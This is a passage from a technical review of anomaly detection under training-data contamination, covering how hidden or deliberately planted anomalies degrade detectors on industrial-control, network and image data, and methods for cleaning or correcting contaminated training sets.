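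A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data, and its parameter ν caps the share of training cases that can fall outside the boundary. If hidden anomalies make up a share ε of the training data, the boundary can exclude them all when ε is below ν but must enclose some when ε is above ν. The SVM measures similarity between cases with a function called a kernel, and a wide, smooth kernel makes it harder for the boundary to bulge around a small group.

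Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the training data varies most and scores a case by its distance from the flat surface that those directions span. Hidden anomalies stop it from detecting similar cases only if they add enough variance to tilt the surface towards themselves. If they make up a fraction ε of the training data and their average lies a distance d from the normal average, they add ε(1 − ε)d² of variance in that direction. Suppose the weakest direction that the detector keeps has a variance of 1, and normal cases hardly leave the surface. Anomalies 6 units off the surface then tilt it once ε reaches about 2.9%, while anomalies 12 units off need only 0.7%. PCA therefore tolerates hidden anomalies that depart from normal in many different directions much better than extreme ones that all lie in the same direction.

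An isolation forest builds trees that split the data at random, assuming that anomalies will be isolated after fewer splits than normal cases. Each tree typically uses a sample of only 256 training cases, which at ε = 1% contains two or three hidden anomalies. If these come from dozens of kinds of attack, most trees contain nothing like a given new attack and isolate it as quickly as they would after training on clean data.

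Histogram-based scoring (HBOS) measures how rare each feature's value is and adds up the results. It ignores combinations of features, so hidden anomalies affect it only by adding to bins that normal data leaves nearly empty.

Two other methods have some built-in protection. The cluster-based method CBLOF scores a case in a small cluster by its distance to the nearest large cluster, so hidden anomalies that form their own small cluster still get high anomaly scores. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimates the centre and spread of the data from its most compact part, which should leave out a small group of outliers.

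### Autoencoders that learn to rebuild anomalies

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which should be high for cases unlike the training data. If the training data contains anomalies, training reduces the error on them too, and their share of the loss is larger than their share of the data. If the initial error on an anomaly is ten times the error on a normal case, anomalies that make up 1% of the data account for about 9% of the initial loss. A network with spare capacity can reduce the total loss by learning to rebuild them.

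Wu and colleagues show more generally that, when a deep detector is trained by gradient descent in small steps, an input's score is approximately its score before training plus one term for each training example. Each term reflects how much training on that example changed the input's score. Training on similar examples lowers the score, so a hidden anomaly makes inputs like itself look benign, much as in a nearest-neighbour method.

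*IMPACT* (2026) reports that time-series detectors that treat all unlabelled data as normal mistook test anomalies for normal cases when they resembled those hidden in the training data. This happened at contamination rates between 2% and 10%, and performance worsened as the rate rose.

### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) gave eleven detectors the same contaminated data. They used SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a data set from a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reports that SWaT has one recording per second, covering seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. After preprocessing, Ozbek and colleagues had 449,919 records with 44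 features, and 12.14% of the records came from attacks.

For ten of the detectors, they split the records at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and trained them only on the normal training records. The eleventh, an autoencoder built on an LSTM (a network with a memory for sequences), reads windows of 30 consecutive records, so they kept its data in time order.

Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the training data in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise alters some normal records instead of adding attacks, using random noise with a standard deviation 15% of each feature's own. The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set, so the largest injection makes ε about 9.1%.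 For every contaminated detector, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on clean labelled validation data, then measured F1 on clean test data. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, worst condition | Attacks missed, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.439 | 20% |
| LOF | 0.876 | 0.216 | 14% |
| ABOD | 0.874 | 0.200 | 20% |
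| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.565 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 5) | 0.848 | 0.200 | 23% |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.746 | 29% |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.768 | 31% |
| HBOS | 0.771 | 0.764 | 34% |
| CBLOF | 0.754 | 0.572 | 39% |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.733 | 42% |
| MCD | 0.726 | 0.600 | 32% |

Randomly injecting only 1% contamination into the training data cut F1 from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. The same injection left the nearest-neighbour detector at 0.335 and ABOD at 0.305. In their worst conditions, LOF, ABOD and the nearest-neighbour detector did no better than flagging every record, which would give an F1 of 0.217 at this share of attacks. Isolation forest, HBOS, PCA and the one-class SVM never lost more than 0.068 in F1, but they started with lower scores and missed between 29% and 42% of attacks even when trained on clean data.

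The number of attack records in the training sample helps explain why 1% contamination is enough to make the neighbour-based detectors collapse. To save computation, the researchers trained these detectors on 50,000 records. At 1% contamination, about 500 of those would be attacks, or roughly 14 for each of the 36 attack types if the sample covers them evenly, and the nearest-neighbour detector needs only five neighbours. The one-class SVM also trained on 50,000 records and barely suffered, so the smaller sample alone does not explain the collapse. Nor does ν explain the SVM's stability, because ν was 1% and ε reached 9%. The SVM's smooth boundary is a likelier reason.

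MCD was not the steadiest detector despite its trimming, losing 0.126 in its worst condition. The ordinary autoencoder declined gradually, to 0.566 after 10% random injection. Its narrowest layer has 64 units, more than the 44 features it reconstructs, so its architecture alone did not force it to compress the data or prevent it from learning attack records.

The LSTM autoencoder, by contrast, had already suffered nearly all of its performance loss at 1% contamination. The contamination method may exaggerate the damage. The experimenters added individual attack records to the end of a continuous normal recording and then cut the result into windows. If those records followed one another in random order, the network learned to reconstruct jumbled sequences that no real plant would produce.

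Similarity-targeted injection was often milder than random injection at low rates, probably because the records nearest the normal average come from a few attacks, which would leave the others detectable. At 10%, however, it caused severe losses for LOF, ABOD and the nearest-neighbour detector. Feature noise changed little for any detector, but this result holds only for small random disturbances. Ozbek and colleagues caution that it does not cover coordinated or persistent sensor faults.

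The ranking on clean data also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. LOF's F1 and miss rate imply a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5%, compared with about 0.14% for PCA. If attacks made up 0.1% of the test data and the thresholds stayed the same, about 6% of LOF's alarms would be genuine, compared with about 34% of PCA's. Even at the test's actual prevalence, PCA has the higher expected F1 once the chance of 1% random contamination exceeds about one in seven, assuming PCA then suffers its worst loss.

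Ozbek and colleagues list several limits. They used one data set, and their contamination imitates careless data handling, not the worst an attacker could do. They also tuned the detectors unevenly. Among the simpler methods, they tuned only PCA and the SVM, but they tried 426 and 216 configurations of the two neural networks. They chose the final network configurations partly for a high F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection. This gave the networks an advantage in robustness, so their losses under random injection are stronger evidence that contamination harms them.

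The researchers also note that the random split can put neighbouring moments into different parts of the data. This probably makes neighbour-based methods look better with clean training data, and worse with contaminated data, than they otherwise would. With clean training data, many normal test records have a near-duplicate from a second earlier in the training set, which keeps false alarms down. After contamination, many test attacks have one too, which helps hide them. Contamination would do less to hide a new kind of attack.

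The clean validation labels made it possible to choose the best available threshold for each detector trained on contaminated data. An operator without such labels, or with contaminated reference data, could get worse results.

### Gradual losses on network traffic

Contamination also degrades network intrusion detectors, though deep models usually degrade gradually. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) tested six deep detectors with attacks making up 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% of the training data, over 20 runs per setting. Nkashama and colleagues extended the tests in 2024. In both studies, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on a labelled fifth of the test data and measured performance on the rest. The losses vary, as the 2024 results on CIC 2018 traffic show.

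| F1 (%) by contamination rate | 0% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuTraLAD (learns from transformed copies of records) | 61.7 | 49.1 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| Autoencoder | 60.2 | 42.2 | 28.3 | 23.4 |
| DUAD (autoencoder that filters its own training data) | 57.3 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 43.3 |
| ALAD (generative network) | 49.5 | 39.8 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| DAGMM (mixture of bell curves) | 41.7 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 15.9 |
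| DSEBM (energy-based model) | 32.9 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

DSEBM looks the most stable, but its score was low to begin with. DUAD's repeated filtering helped, and the cleaning method in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) works without a value for ε. Design details also matter. The score of the 2022 study's autoencoder, which had an extra penalty on its compressed representation, fell only from 63.0% to 42.0%.

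DAGMM is the closest of the six to the bell-curve example above. It fits a mixture of bell curves to compressed data and has no way to set outliers aside. On KDDCUP, an intrusion data set more than 20 years old, its F1 fell from 93.8% to 40.7% at 12% contamination. According to the 2022 study, the hidden attacks distort the density estimate and push normal cases into regions of low density. Contamination can therefore raise the false-positive rate as well as the false-negative rate.

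The threshold determines whether contamination leads mainly to missed anomalies or to false alarms. On KDDCUP, DSEBM still caught about 99% of attacks at 12% contamination, but its precision fell from 94.1% to 86.7%. The threshold was low enough that the detector kept catching attacks but raised more false alarms.

The 2022 study also tested which attacks a contaminated detector misses. When attacks of all kinds made up 5% of the training data, the autoencoder flagged more benign traffic by mistake but caught more of some attacks, including infiltration and SQL injection (malicious database commands), because the mixture had blurred its boundary between benign and malicious traffic. When botnet traffic alone made up 1% of the training data, the autoencoder missed that attack completely. Its overall F1 fell only from 63% to 53%, so an operator who watched only that figure might not notice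 that the detector no longer caught botnet traffic.

The CIC 2018 figures are also harder to interpret because the nominal 0% condition may already contain hidden anomalies. In the 2022 study, infiltration attacks overlapped heavily with benign traffic, possibly because whole stages of the infiltration attack are labelled benign in this data set, as Flood and colleagues found. Nkashama and colleagues' results on a revised version of the data are consistent with this explanation. Without added contamination, the detectors performed better than on the original data, but their performance fell steeply as contamination rose.

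Ozbek and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder also declined gradually, so the two lines of work agree on that design. But the network studies do not test neighbour-based detectors, and their contamination levels start at 5%, except in tests with a single kind of attack, so they would not show a collapse at 1% like that of LOF. All of these experiments contaminate the training data with the same kinds of attack that appear in the test data, which makes hidden anomalies as harmful as random ones can be.

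### Contamination planted on purpose

In the experiments above, attack records entered the training data mostly by chance. An attacker who can influence that data can choose which ones go in, and ε is then a poor measure of the harm.

PCA is the clearest example. Ozbek and colleagues found it among the steadiest detectors under random contamination, yet it was an early target for deliberate poisoning. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a PCA detector that looks for unusual traffic volumes on a backbone network, the main links between a provider's sites. Adding traffic that raised the volume on the affected links by an average of 10% increased the detector's false-negative rate from 4% to 24%. The variance formula suggests that poisoning does more harm because randomly chosen attacks spread variance over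 many directions, while an attacker can concentrate it where it will hide one planned attack.

The same group then compared three poisoning schemes and developed a defence in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) later reported in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that replacing PCA with a more robust estimate of the normal subspace made the detector resilient and kept its false-positive rate lower under poisoning.

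An industrial plant's behaviour drifts, so operators regularly retrain its neural anomaly detector on recent readings, usually those that raised no alarm. An attacker who controls a sensor can use this retraining to shift the detector's model of normal behaviour towards a planned attack. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) concluded that these detectors resist poisoning better than the neural networks used for malware detection and image processing, but Kravchik and colleagues then showed that stronger methods could poison them. In simulations based on seven SWaT attacks, they hid each attack from an autoencoder in at least some settings.

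Two simple changes made poisoning harder. Longer input sequences generally forced the attacker to plant more data, and when the researchers repeated some attempts with the alarm threshold halved from 0.2 to 0.1, many failed. On SWaT, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the original setting was higher than operators needed and made attacks easier. In a noisier plant, lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms.

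*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to a simulated chemical plant, where the control system reacts to false readings. This reaction can make the planted data easier to notice and the attack less effective. Tests on fixed recordings leave out this reaction, so they may overstate what an attacker can do in a running plant.

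Evaluation can also miss deliberate contamination. The attacker wants to hide one attack while the detector behaves normally on everything else, so the false-positive rate and average F1 may hardly change. A clean labelled validation set is unlikely to reveal the problem unless it contains that attack. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* argues that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns what could happen and not only what happens on average, and calls for theoretical analysis of specific attacks on specific algorithms. Ozbek and colleagues likewise caution that the milder effect of their similarity-targeted injection does not show that random contamination is worse than an optimised attack.

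An operator can't count on clean data to dilute planted data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could give a model a hidden backdoor once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples.

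## Cleaning contaminated benign data, and its limits

Adding clean data may not dilute hidden anomalies, so an operator can try to find them and limit their effect on the detector. But finding them takes a detector, and the only data for training one is contaminated. Cleaning methods get around this by assuming that anomalies behave differently from benign cases during training, even when they are unlabelled. Some methods delete suspected anomalies or reduce their weight. Others guess their labels as training proceeds or turn them into labelled positives. One leaves the training data unchanged and corrects the scores afterwards.

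### Deleting suspects and training again

A detector that has learned its own hidden anomalies will score them as benign, so it is a poor judge of its own training data. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*, get round this by scoring each case mainly with models that never saw it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training images at random into five subsets.
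2. Train a separate detector on each subset.
3. Score every training image with all five detectors and average the scores.
4. Keep the 40% of images with the lowest averages and train the final detector on those.

When one detector trains on each of five subsets of the data, an unusual defect gets a low anomaly score from the detector that trained on it and high scores from the other four, while a benign image resembles images in every subset. Using five subsets left fewer anomalies among the kept images than using one, three or seven. With fewer subsets, each detector trains on more of the anomalies, and with seven, each has too few benign images to learn from.

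Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on Real-IAD, a collection of 150,000 images of 30 kinds of industrial object. AUC was 93.4% with clean training data, 91.5% at ε = 10%, 89.8% at 20% and 87.0% at 40%. SoftPatch, an older method that discards stored image features in sparse regions, did better at the two higher rates, with AUCs of 90.5% and 89.3%.

Their comparison leaves out the base detector, Dinomaly, trained without filtering. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, ran Dinomaly unfiltered on the same benchmark and got 92.4%, 91.4%, 90.0% and 87.8%. The two teams' training settings may differ, but the figures are close enough to suggest that most of the result comes from the base detector rather than the filtering.

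*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* looks for suspects in the first moments of training. It trains a simple autoencoder for only ten rounds. After each round t it measures the cosine similarity s(t) between a record and its reconstruction, which compares their directions and ignores their size. Each record then gets a single number:

instability = standard deviation of s(t) − s(t − 1) over the ten rounds

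The reconstructions of benign records should improve steadily, while those of anomalies fluctuate. An isolation forest identifies the records whose reconstructions are unusually unstable, the method deletes them, and any detector can train on the rest.

Across eight detectors and ten data sets, this cleaning improved F1 by 11.2% on average. The detectors most damaged by contamination improved the most. On the KDD intrusion data, LOF's average F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.76, while an autoencoder's stayed at 0.93 and an isolation forest's fell from 0.58 to 0.56. The method had trouble once anomalies exceeded about 23% of the data.

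It also deletes records from data that contains no anomalies at all. In the experiments it kept at least 90% of benign records, but when anomalies are rare, even a small error rate can delete far more benign records than anomalies. In a dataset of one million records with 1,000 anomalies, deleting 5% of the benign records would discard 49,950 of them to remove at most 1,000 anomalies. Losing a random 5% would do little harm, but most of the wrongly deleted records lay in sparse regions or at their edges, where unusual but legitimate behaviour is found.

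*Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (Das and Bhuyan, 2026) keeps every image but gives less weight to those with a high training loss. Within each batch, the method chooses the weights that minimise the weighted loss, subject to a limit on how far the weights may be from equal. With one common measure of that distance, the weight is proportional to exp(−loss/λ), so at λ = 1 an image whose loss is 3 higher than another's counts for 5% as much. The method does not need ε, though it uses a small set of labelled anomalies. Benign images that are hard to fit lose weight just as anomalies do.

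### Memory distillation at 40% contamination

The strongest recent figures come from Safarov and colleagues' method, MeDS, which builds on a nearest-neighbour detector that stores features of small image patches. MeDS draws 100 random samples of these features, each containing 10% of them, and averages a patch's distance to its closest match in each sample. A one-off defect has only a 10% chance of being in each sample, so it is usually far from every feature there, while a benign patch nearly always has similar patches in the sample.

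The second stage trains a new network to reproduce those averaged distances. Neural networks tend to fit common patterns before rare ones, so a short training run sharpens the difference between benign and anomalous patches. The third stage continues training on images whose highest patch score falls below

cut-off = median score + k × median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is a measure of spread that a few extreme scores barely affect. The multiplier k rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the network trains first on the less suspicious half of the images and then on gradually more of them.

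Safarov and colleagues tested the method on MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of industrial objects and textures, using one model for all product categories.

| AUC (%) on MVTec AD | ε = 0 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly, no cleaning | 99.64 | 95.19 | 92.16 | 87.38 |
| Dinomaly with MeDS | 99.37 | 99.49 | 99.31 | 99.16 |
| SoftPatch | 98.80 | 98.10 | 96.89 | 93.58 |
| FUN-AD | 81.89 | 95.49 | 96.06 | 97.70 |

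MeDS used the same settings at every contamination rate. It lost 0.27 points on clean data, probably because the cut-off excludes some informative benign images.

The test favoured cleaning in one respect, because the contaminating images came from the test set and also stayed in it. The uncleaned detector had therefore trained on some of the defects it then had to find. Defects in a factory are mostly new, so a detector there has less to gain from forgetting particular images. On Real-IAD, MeDS raised Dinomaly's AUC at 40% contamination from 87.8% to 91.0%, a gain of about 3 points, compared with nearly 12 on MVTec AD.

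### Guessing the labels during training

Deleting a hidden anomaly throws away an example of what the detector should find. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, use the suspects instead. Each training case i gets an unknown label y, which is 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a benign case, and the detector has two losses built on the same network. The benign loss Lₙ is small when a case looks benign, and the anomaly loss Lₐ is small when it looks anomalous. In a detector that pulls benign cases towards a centre, Lₙ can be the squared distance to the centre and Lₐ its reciprocal. The total is

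loss = Σ [(1 − yᵢ) Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢ Lₐ(xᵢ)], with Σ yᵢ = εN

where N is the number of cases. Training alternates between the labels and the network. For each batch, the algorithm

1. computes Lₙ − Lₐ for every case with the current network,
2. labels the share ε with the largest differences as anomalies and the rest as benign,
3. holds those labels fixed and takes one training step to reduce the total loss,
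4. moves to the next batch and guesses afresh.

With full batches and exact updates, no step can increase the loss, so the procedure settles at a local optimum. The labels can still be wrong. In the example with a centre, the algorithm labels the farthest cases as anomalies and then pushes them farther away, which makes it more likely to choose them again. If it mislabels an unusual benign case early on, it can therefore keep mislabelling it.

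Qiu and colleagues also tried a soft version, in which a suspected anomaly gets y = 0.5 and the network minimises the average of the two losses. This allows for a wrong guess, much as label smoothing allows for a wrong recorded label. At test time both versions score cases with Lₙ alone, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, one class served as benign and the other nine supplied the anomalies. At ε = 10%, a detector trained without cleaning had an AUC of 91.3%. Filtering raised it to 93.5%, and both versions of Latent Outlier Exposure reached 94.9%, compared with 95.7% for training on clean data. On some tabular medical datasets, Latent Outlier Exposure did better with contaminated data than with clean data, because the detector learned from the hidden anomalies. Those anomalies were noisy copies of anomalies in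 the test set, which probably made them unusually useful for training.

On surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, the hard labels did worse than no cleaning. Their AUC was 82.3% against 85.2% at ε = 10%, and 59.6% against 76.0% at ε = 20%. The soft version did better than both, with 86.8% at 10% and 79.2% at 20%. The hard labels may have done badly partly because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so anomalies come in runs of similar cases.

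The method needs ε to set a quota, because without one it could label far too many cases as anomalies, or none. On CIFAR-10, with true rates between 5% and 20%, the hard version lost at most 1.4% when the assumed rate was off by five percentage points. The quota is harder to apply when anomalies are rare. Qiu and colleagues apply it within each batch, and at ε = 0.1% about 88% of batches of 128 cases contain no anomaly. Even the smallest possible quota, one case per batch, would mark a benign case as an anomaly in at least those batches.

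Estimating the contamination rate ε beforehand is a separate research problem. Patra and Ben Taieb describe one approach that uses a similar data set whose rate is known, and another that fits a mixture model to the anomaly scores.

### Turning suspects into labelled positives

*IMPACT* goes further and relabels suspects as positives for good. It works on windows of time-series data, with ten labelled anomalies from each known class, and it judges each training window by its effect on a validation set. After an initial round of training, it computes an influence score:

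influence of window i = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on window i, gᵥ is the gradient of the loss on the validation set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score estimates how the validation loss would change if the window were given slightly more weight in training. A positive score indicates an estimated increase in that loss, and the method flips the label of every supposedly benign window with a positive score.

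Flipping a harmful window's label to anomalous should reduce validation loss twice as much as deleting the window. Deletion removes the window's pull on the network, and flipping also adds an equal pull in the opposite direction, as long as the window's score is still below the level the loss sets for anomalies. With N training windows, the estimated fall in validation loss is influence/N for a deletion and 2 × influence/N for a flip.

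At 2% contamination, the full method had the highest AUC of 15 methods on all eight data sets. Flipping the suspects' labels was only slightly better than deleting the suspects, which lowered AUC by 0.15 to 1.9 points, much of it within the variation between runs. Keeping them as benign lowered AUC by 1.2 to 11.5 points. Flipping helped more on some data sets when all the labelled anomalies came from a single class, by about 3 points on brain recordings of epileptic seizures, presumably because the suspects then included kinds of anomaly missing from the labelled ones.

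Wrongly flipping a benign window's label does more harm than wrongly deleting the window, because it creates a spurious positive. Suppose 10,000 windows include 200 anomalies, and the scores flag all 200 along with 2% of the benign windows. The flipped set then contains 200 genuine positives and 196 spurious ones. Flipping windows at random, also tested in the experiment, did worse than deleting the suspected anomalies on every data set.

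Errors and gaps in the validation set also affect the cleaning. If the validation data contains the same hidden anomalies, marked as benign, then training on them as benign lowers the validation loss, and the influence score favours keeping them. If the validation data lacks some legitimate kind of behaviour, the score gives no reason to keep the windows that show it.

FUN-AD has a related weakness. It trains a classifier on labels it assigns itself. To assign them, it measures each case's distance to its nearest neighbours, rescales these distances to a fixed range and applies a threshold. At least one case is always at the top of that range, so the method labels some cases as anomalies even when there are none. This explains why, in the MVTec AD table, its AUC is 81.9% on clean data but 97.7% when 40% of the data is anomalous.

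### Correcting the scores after training

An operator who bought a finished detector may have no access to its training data. Patra and Ben Taieb's method, EPHAD, needs only the detector's scores and a second opinion T(x), which is higher for cases that look more benign. In principle it reweights the density that the detector learned from contaminated data:

adjusted density = training density × exp(T(x)/β) / Z

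Z is the average of exp(T(x)/β) over the training mixture, and it keeps the total probability at 1. Taking logarithms and dropping the constant turns this into a correction to the anomaly score:

adjusted score = s(x) − T(x)/β

A small β trusts the evidence and a large one trusts the original detector. The adjusted density is closer to the true benign density, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exactly when

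average of T(x)/β over benign cases > log Z

Suppose ε = 10%, β = 0.5 and the evidence is perfect, with T = 1 for every benign case and T = 0 for every anomaly. The left side of the condition is then 2. Z is 0.9 × e² + 0.1 = 6.75, and its logarithm is 1.91, so the condition holds. The anomalies' share of the adjusted density falls from 10% to 0.1/6.75, or about 1.5%.

Now suppose the evidence gives T = 1 to only half the benign cases and T = 0 to the other half and to the anomalies. No anomaly gets a higher T than a benign case, yet the left side falls to 1 and log Z is 1.35, so the correction makes the density worse. To be useful, the evidence has to give nearly all benign cases the same T.

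It may not agree about the rare ones. If the evidence is wrong about 1% of benign cases and gives them T = 0, the left side is 1.98 and log Z is 1.90. The condition still holds, but the correction makes those cases look e², or about 7.4, times less probable relative to other benign cases. A rare kind of benign case has little effect on an average over all of them, so the correction can pass this test and still raise false alarms on that kind.

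Patra and Ben Taieb tested EPHAD at ε = 10%. For images, the evidence came from CLIP, a model that compares pictures with written descriptions such as "missing wire". For tabular data, it came from LOF, computed on the test cases.

| Detector and data | AUC, detector alone | AUC, evidence alone | AUC, combined (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM, MVTec AD | 77.9% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| COPOD, glass samples | 76.1% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
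| CFLOW, CIFAR-10 | 65.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Isolation forest, handwritten digits (pendigits) | 81.9% | 47.2% | 55.6% |
| Reverse Distillation, Real-IAD | 89.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

When the detector and the evidence are about equally good, combining them can beat either alone. On CIFAR-10 the evidence was so strong that it would have worked better without the detector. In the last two rows, adding weak evidence to a good detector made its results much worse. A version that sets β automatically from the test scores recovered only part of the loss on Real-IAD, reaching 72.8%. Choosing β well requires some labelled cases or prior knowledge of which source to trust.

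### What the methods ask of the operator

| Method | Needs ε? | Labelled data for cleaning | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-subset filtering | No, but keeps a fixed 40% | None | Share of data to keep |
| Early training dynamics | No | None | Isolation forest's cut-off |
| Loss-based weights | No | A few anomalies | Limit on unequal weights |
| MeDS | No, but needs a benign majority | None | Same settings at every ε tested |
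| Latent Outlier Exposure | Yes | None | Hard or soft labels |
| IMPACT | No | A validation set and ten anomalies per known class | Influence cut-off fixed at zero |
| EPHAD | No | None, but needs outside evidence | β |

Only IMPACT needs a trustworthy validation set for its cleaning, but experiments with the other methods often used one anyway. For example, *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* set aside a fifth of its test data to choose alarm thresholds and decide when to stop training. Methods that don't take ε as an input also still need a rule that determines how much data to discard, such as keeping 40% of the data or deleting whatever an isolation forest flags as anomalous.

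The gains also depend on the data. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* compared several cleaning techniques on four public equipment-monitoring data sets, which covered tabular and time-series data, with both sudden faults and gradual wear. Cleaning could improve on classical detectors, with the largest gains on time series, but it took substantially more computation. The effect of contamination depended on the structure and distribution of the anomalies as well as their share of the data.

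### Few, scattered and hard to fit

Most of these methods assume that hidden anomalies are few, that they differ from one another, and that a model learns them more slowly than benign cases. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. EPHAD is an exception, since its evidence can come from elsewhere.

In experiments, five-subset filtering loses its lead at 20% contamination, and the early-dynamics method performs poorly above about 23%. MeDS remains effective up to 40%, but its median cut-off requires most cases to be benign.

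Experimenters test the second part much less, because their contamination is usually scattered by design. For their tabular data, Qiu and colleagues made each hidden anomaly by taking one from the test set and adding random noise with the same variance as the anomalies. The noise makes the anomalies' spread about 1.4 times as wide in each feature and breaks up any tight group among them. Patra and Ben Taieb did the same with their tabular data. Safarov and colleagues sampled evenly across defect types, so no single defect dominated.

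Real attacks, however, often come in clusters. Suppose a training set contains 20 nearly identical anomalies. Under five-subset filtering, all five subsets will receive at least one 94% of the time, leaving no detector to flag them as anomalous. In MeDS, a random 10% sample of stored features contains at least one of 20 near-identical patches 88% of the time, compared with 10% for a patch that occurs once.

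The third part fails for similar reasons. A neural network fits common patterns first, and a flood of identical requests can be more common and simpler than most legitimate traffic. Such an attack has a low loss and a stable reconstruction early in training, so a method that looks for high loss or instability will miss it. A complicated benign task that runs once a month, however, looks much like an anomaly. Gradual wear causes a different problem, because a failing bearing passes through every state between healthy and broken, leaving no gap between the normal and anomalous data.

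### A backup or a theft

Suppose a company trains a detector on 10,000 records of network traffic. Of these, 9,900 are ordinary daytime connections. The other 100 are nearly identical large transfers to one outside address in the middle of the night. They might be a scheduled backup or an intruder copying out files, and the recorded features are the same in both cases.

| | The transfers are backups | The transfers are theft |
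|---|---|---|
| Keep the cluster | No error | The detector misses later thefts of this kind |
| Delete the cluster | Later backups raise false alarms | The detector can catch later thefts |

A cleaning algorithm that has only these records must treat the cluster the same way whether it is normal or anomalous, because two different splits between normal and anomalous cases produce exactly the same training density. Either ε is zero and normal behaviour includes the backups, or ε is 1% and the cluster is the anomalous part. Collecting more records of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the overall density but doesn't help determine which split is correct.

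Either mistake is serious. If the detector deletes genuine backups from its training data, and backups make up 1% of benign events, it will raise 9,990 false alarms from backups alone in a million events that include 1,000 attacks. Precision would be about 9% even if the detector caught every attack and made no other errors. If it keeps a cluster of thefts in the training data, it will miss nearly every attack of that kind, while its false-positive rate looks excellent.

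Knowing ε would settle this case, but not one with two such clusters of 100 records, one of backups and one of thefts. The correct ε would still be about 1%, but Latent Outlier Exposure would label as anomalous whichever cluster had the larger difference between its two losses, and that might be the backups.

Telling the two explanations apart requires information from outside the training records, such as a labelled example of the theft or a list of scheduled jobs. The evidence term in EPHAD can include this information, but only if the evidence comes from another source. LOF scores computed on the test cases do not provide it, because a cluster that recurs in the test data looks dense and ordinary there too.

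Without that information, the choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly deleting the backups would waste 100 hours of staff time and missing a theft would do harm equivalent to losing 1,900 hours, deleting has the lower expected loss once the chance of theft exceeds 100/2,000, or 5%.

Asking somebody usually takes even less work, and one answer covers all 100 records. Safarov and colleagues show that ranking training images by MeDS score lets a reviewer find all the contaminated ones after checking far fewer images than the uncleaned detector's ranking requires. This works for scattered defects, but a tight cluster tends to rank near the bottom of the list, so a reviewer also needs to check a few records from each dense group.

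## Adding examples on purpose: synthetic anomalies and synthetic benign cases

Besides removing suspect examples from the training data, operators also add examples, usually because they have too few positives to train a classifier. A factory may have thousands of photographs of good products and none of a defect that has not yet occurred. If the operator creates synthetic examples of the missing defects, one-class detection becomes ordinary two-class classification, with the benign data as negatives and the synthetic anomalies as positives.

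Methods for making synthetic anomalies differ in how much they assume about real ones. The method that assumes the least draws random values across the whole range of every feature. Methods for images often damage benign pictures. CutPaste pastes patches into them, and DRAEM blends in textures from elsewhere. Outlier exposure uses real data from an unrelated source. More recently, some teams have described the anomalies they want in words and had a language model or an image editor produce them.

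### What a classifier learns from random noise

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) proved in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that classifying benign data against random noise estimates where the benign data is dense. Suppose the training set holds n benign cases and m synthetic anomalies, and let h(x) be the density of benign data at x divided by the density of the noise there. Among the training cases near x, the share labelled positive is

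m / (m + n × h(x))

With enough data, a classifier learns this share as its posterior, which exceeds 0.5 exactly where h(x) is below m/n. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector therefore flags every case where the density of benign data is less than m/n times the density of the noise.

The number of synthetic anomalies thus determines how strict the detector is. For example, a feature might run from 0 to 100, with benign values in a bell curve around 50 and a standard deviation of 1. With as many noise samples as benign cases, the detector flags anything more than 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, a false-positive rate of 0.66%. With a tenth as many noise samples, the limit moves out to 3.5 standard deviations and the rate falls to 0.054%. In a million benign events, these rates would produce about 6,600 and 540 false alarms, respectively.

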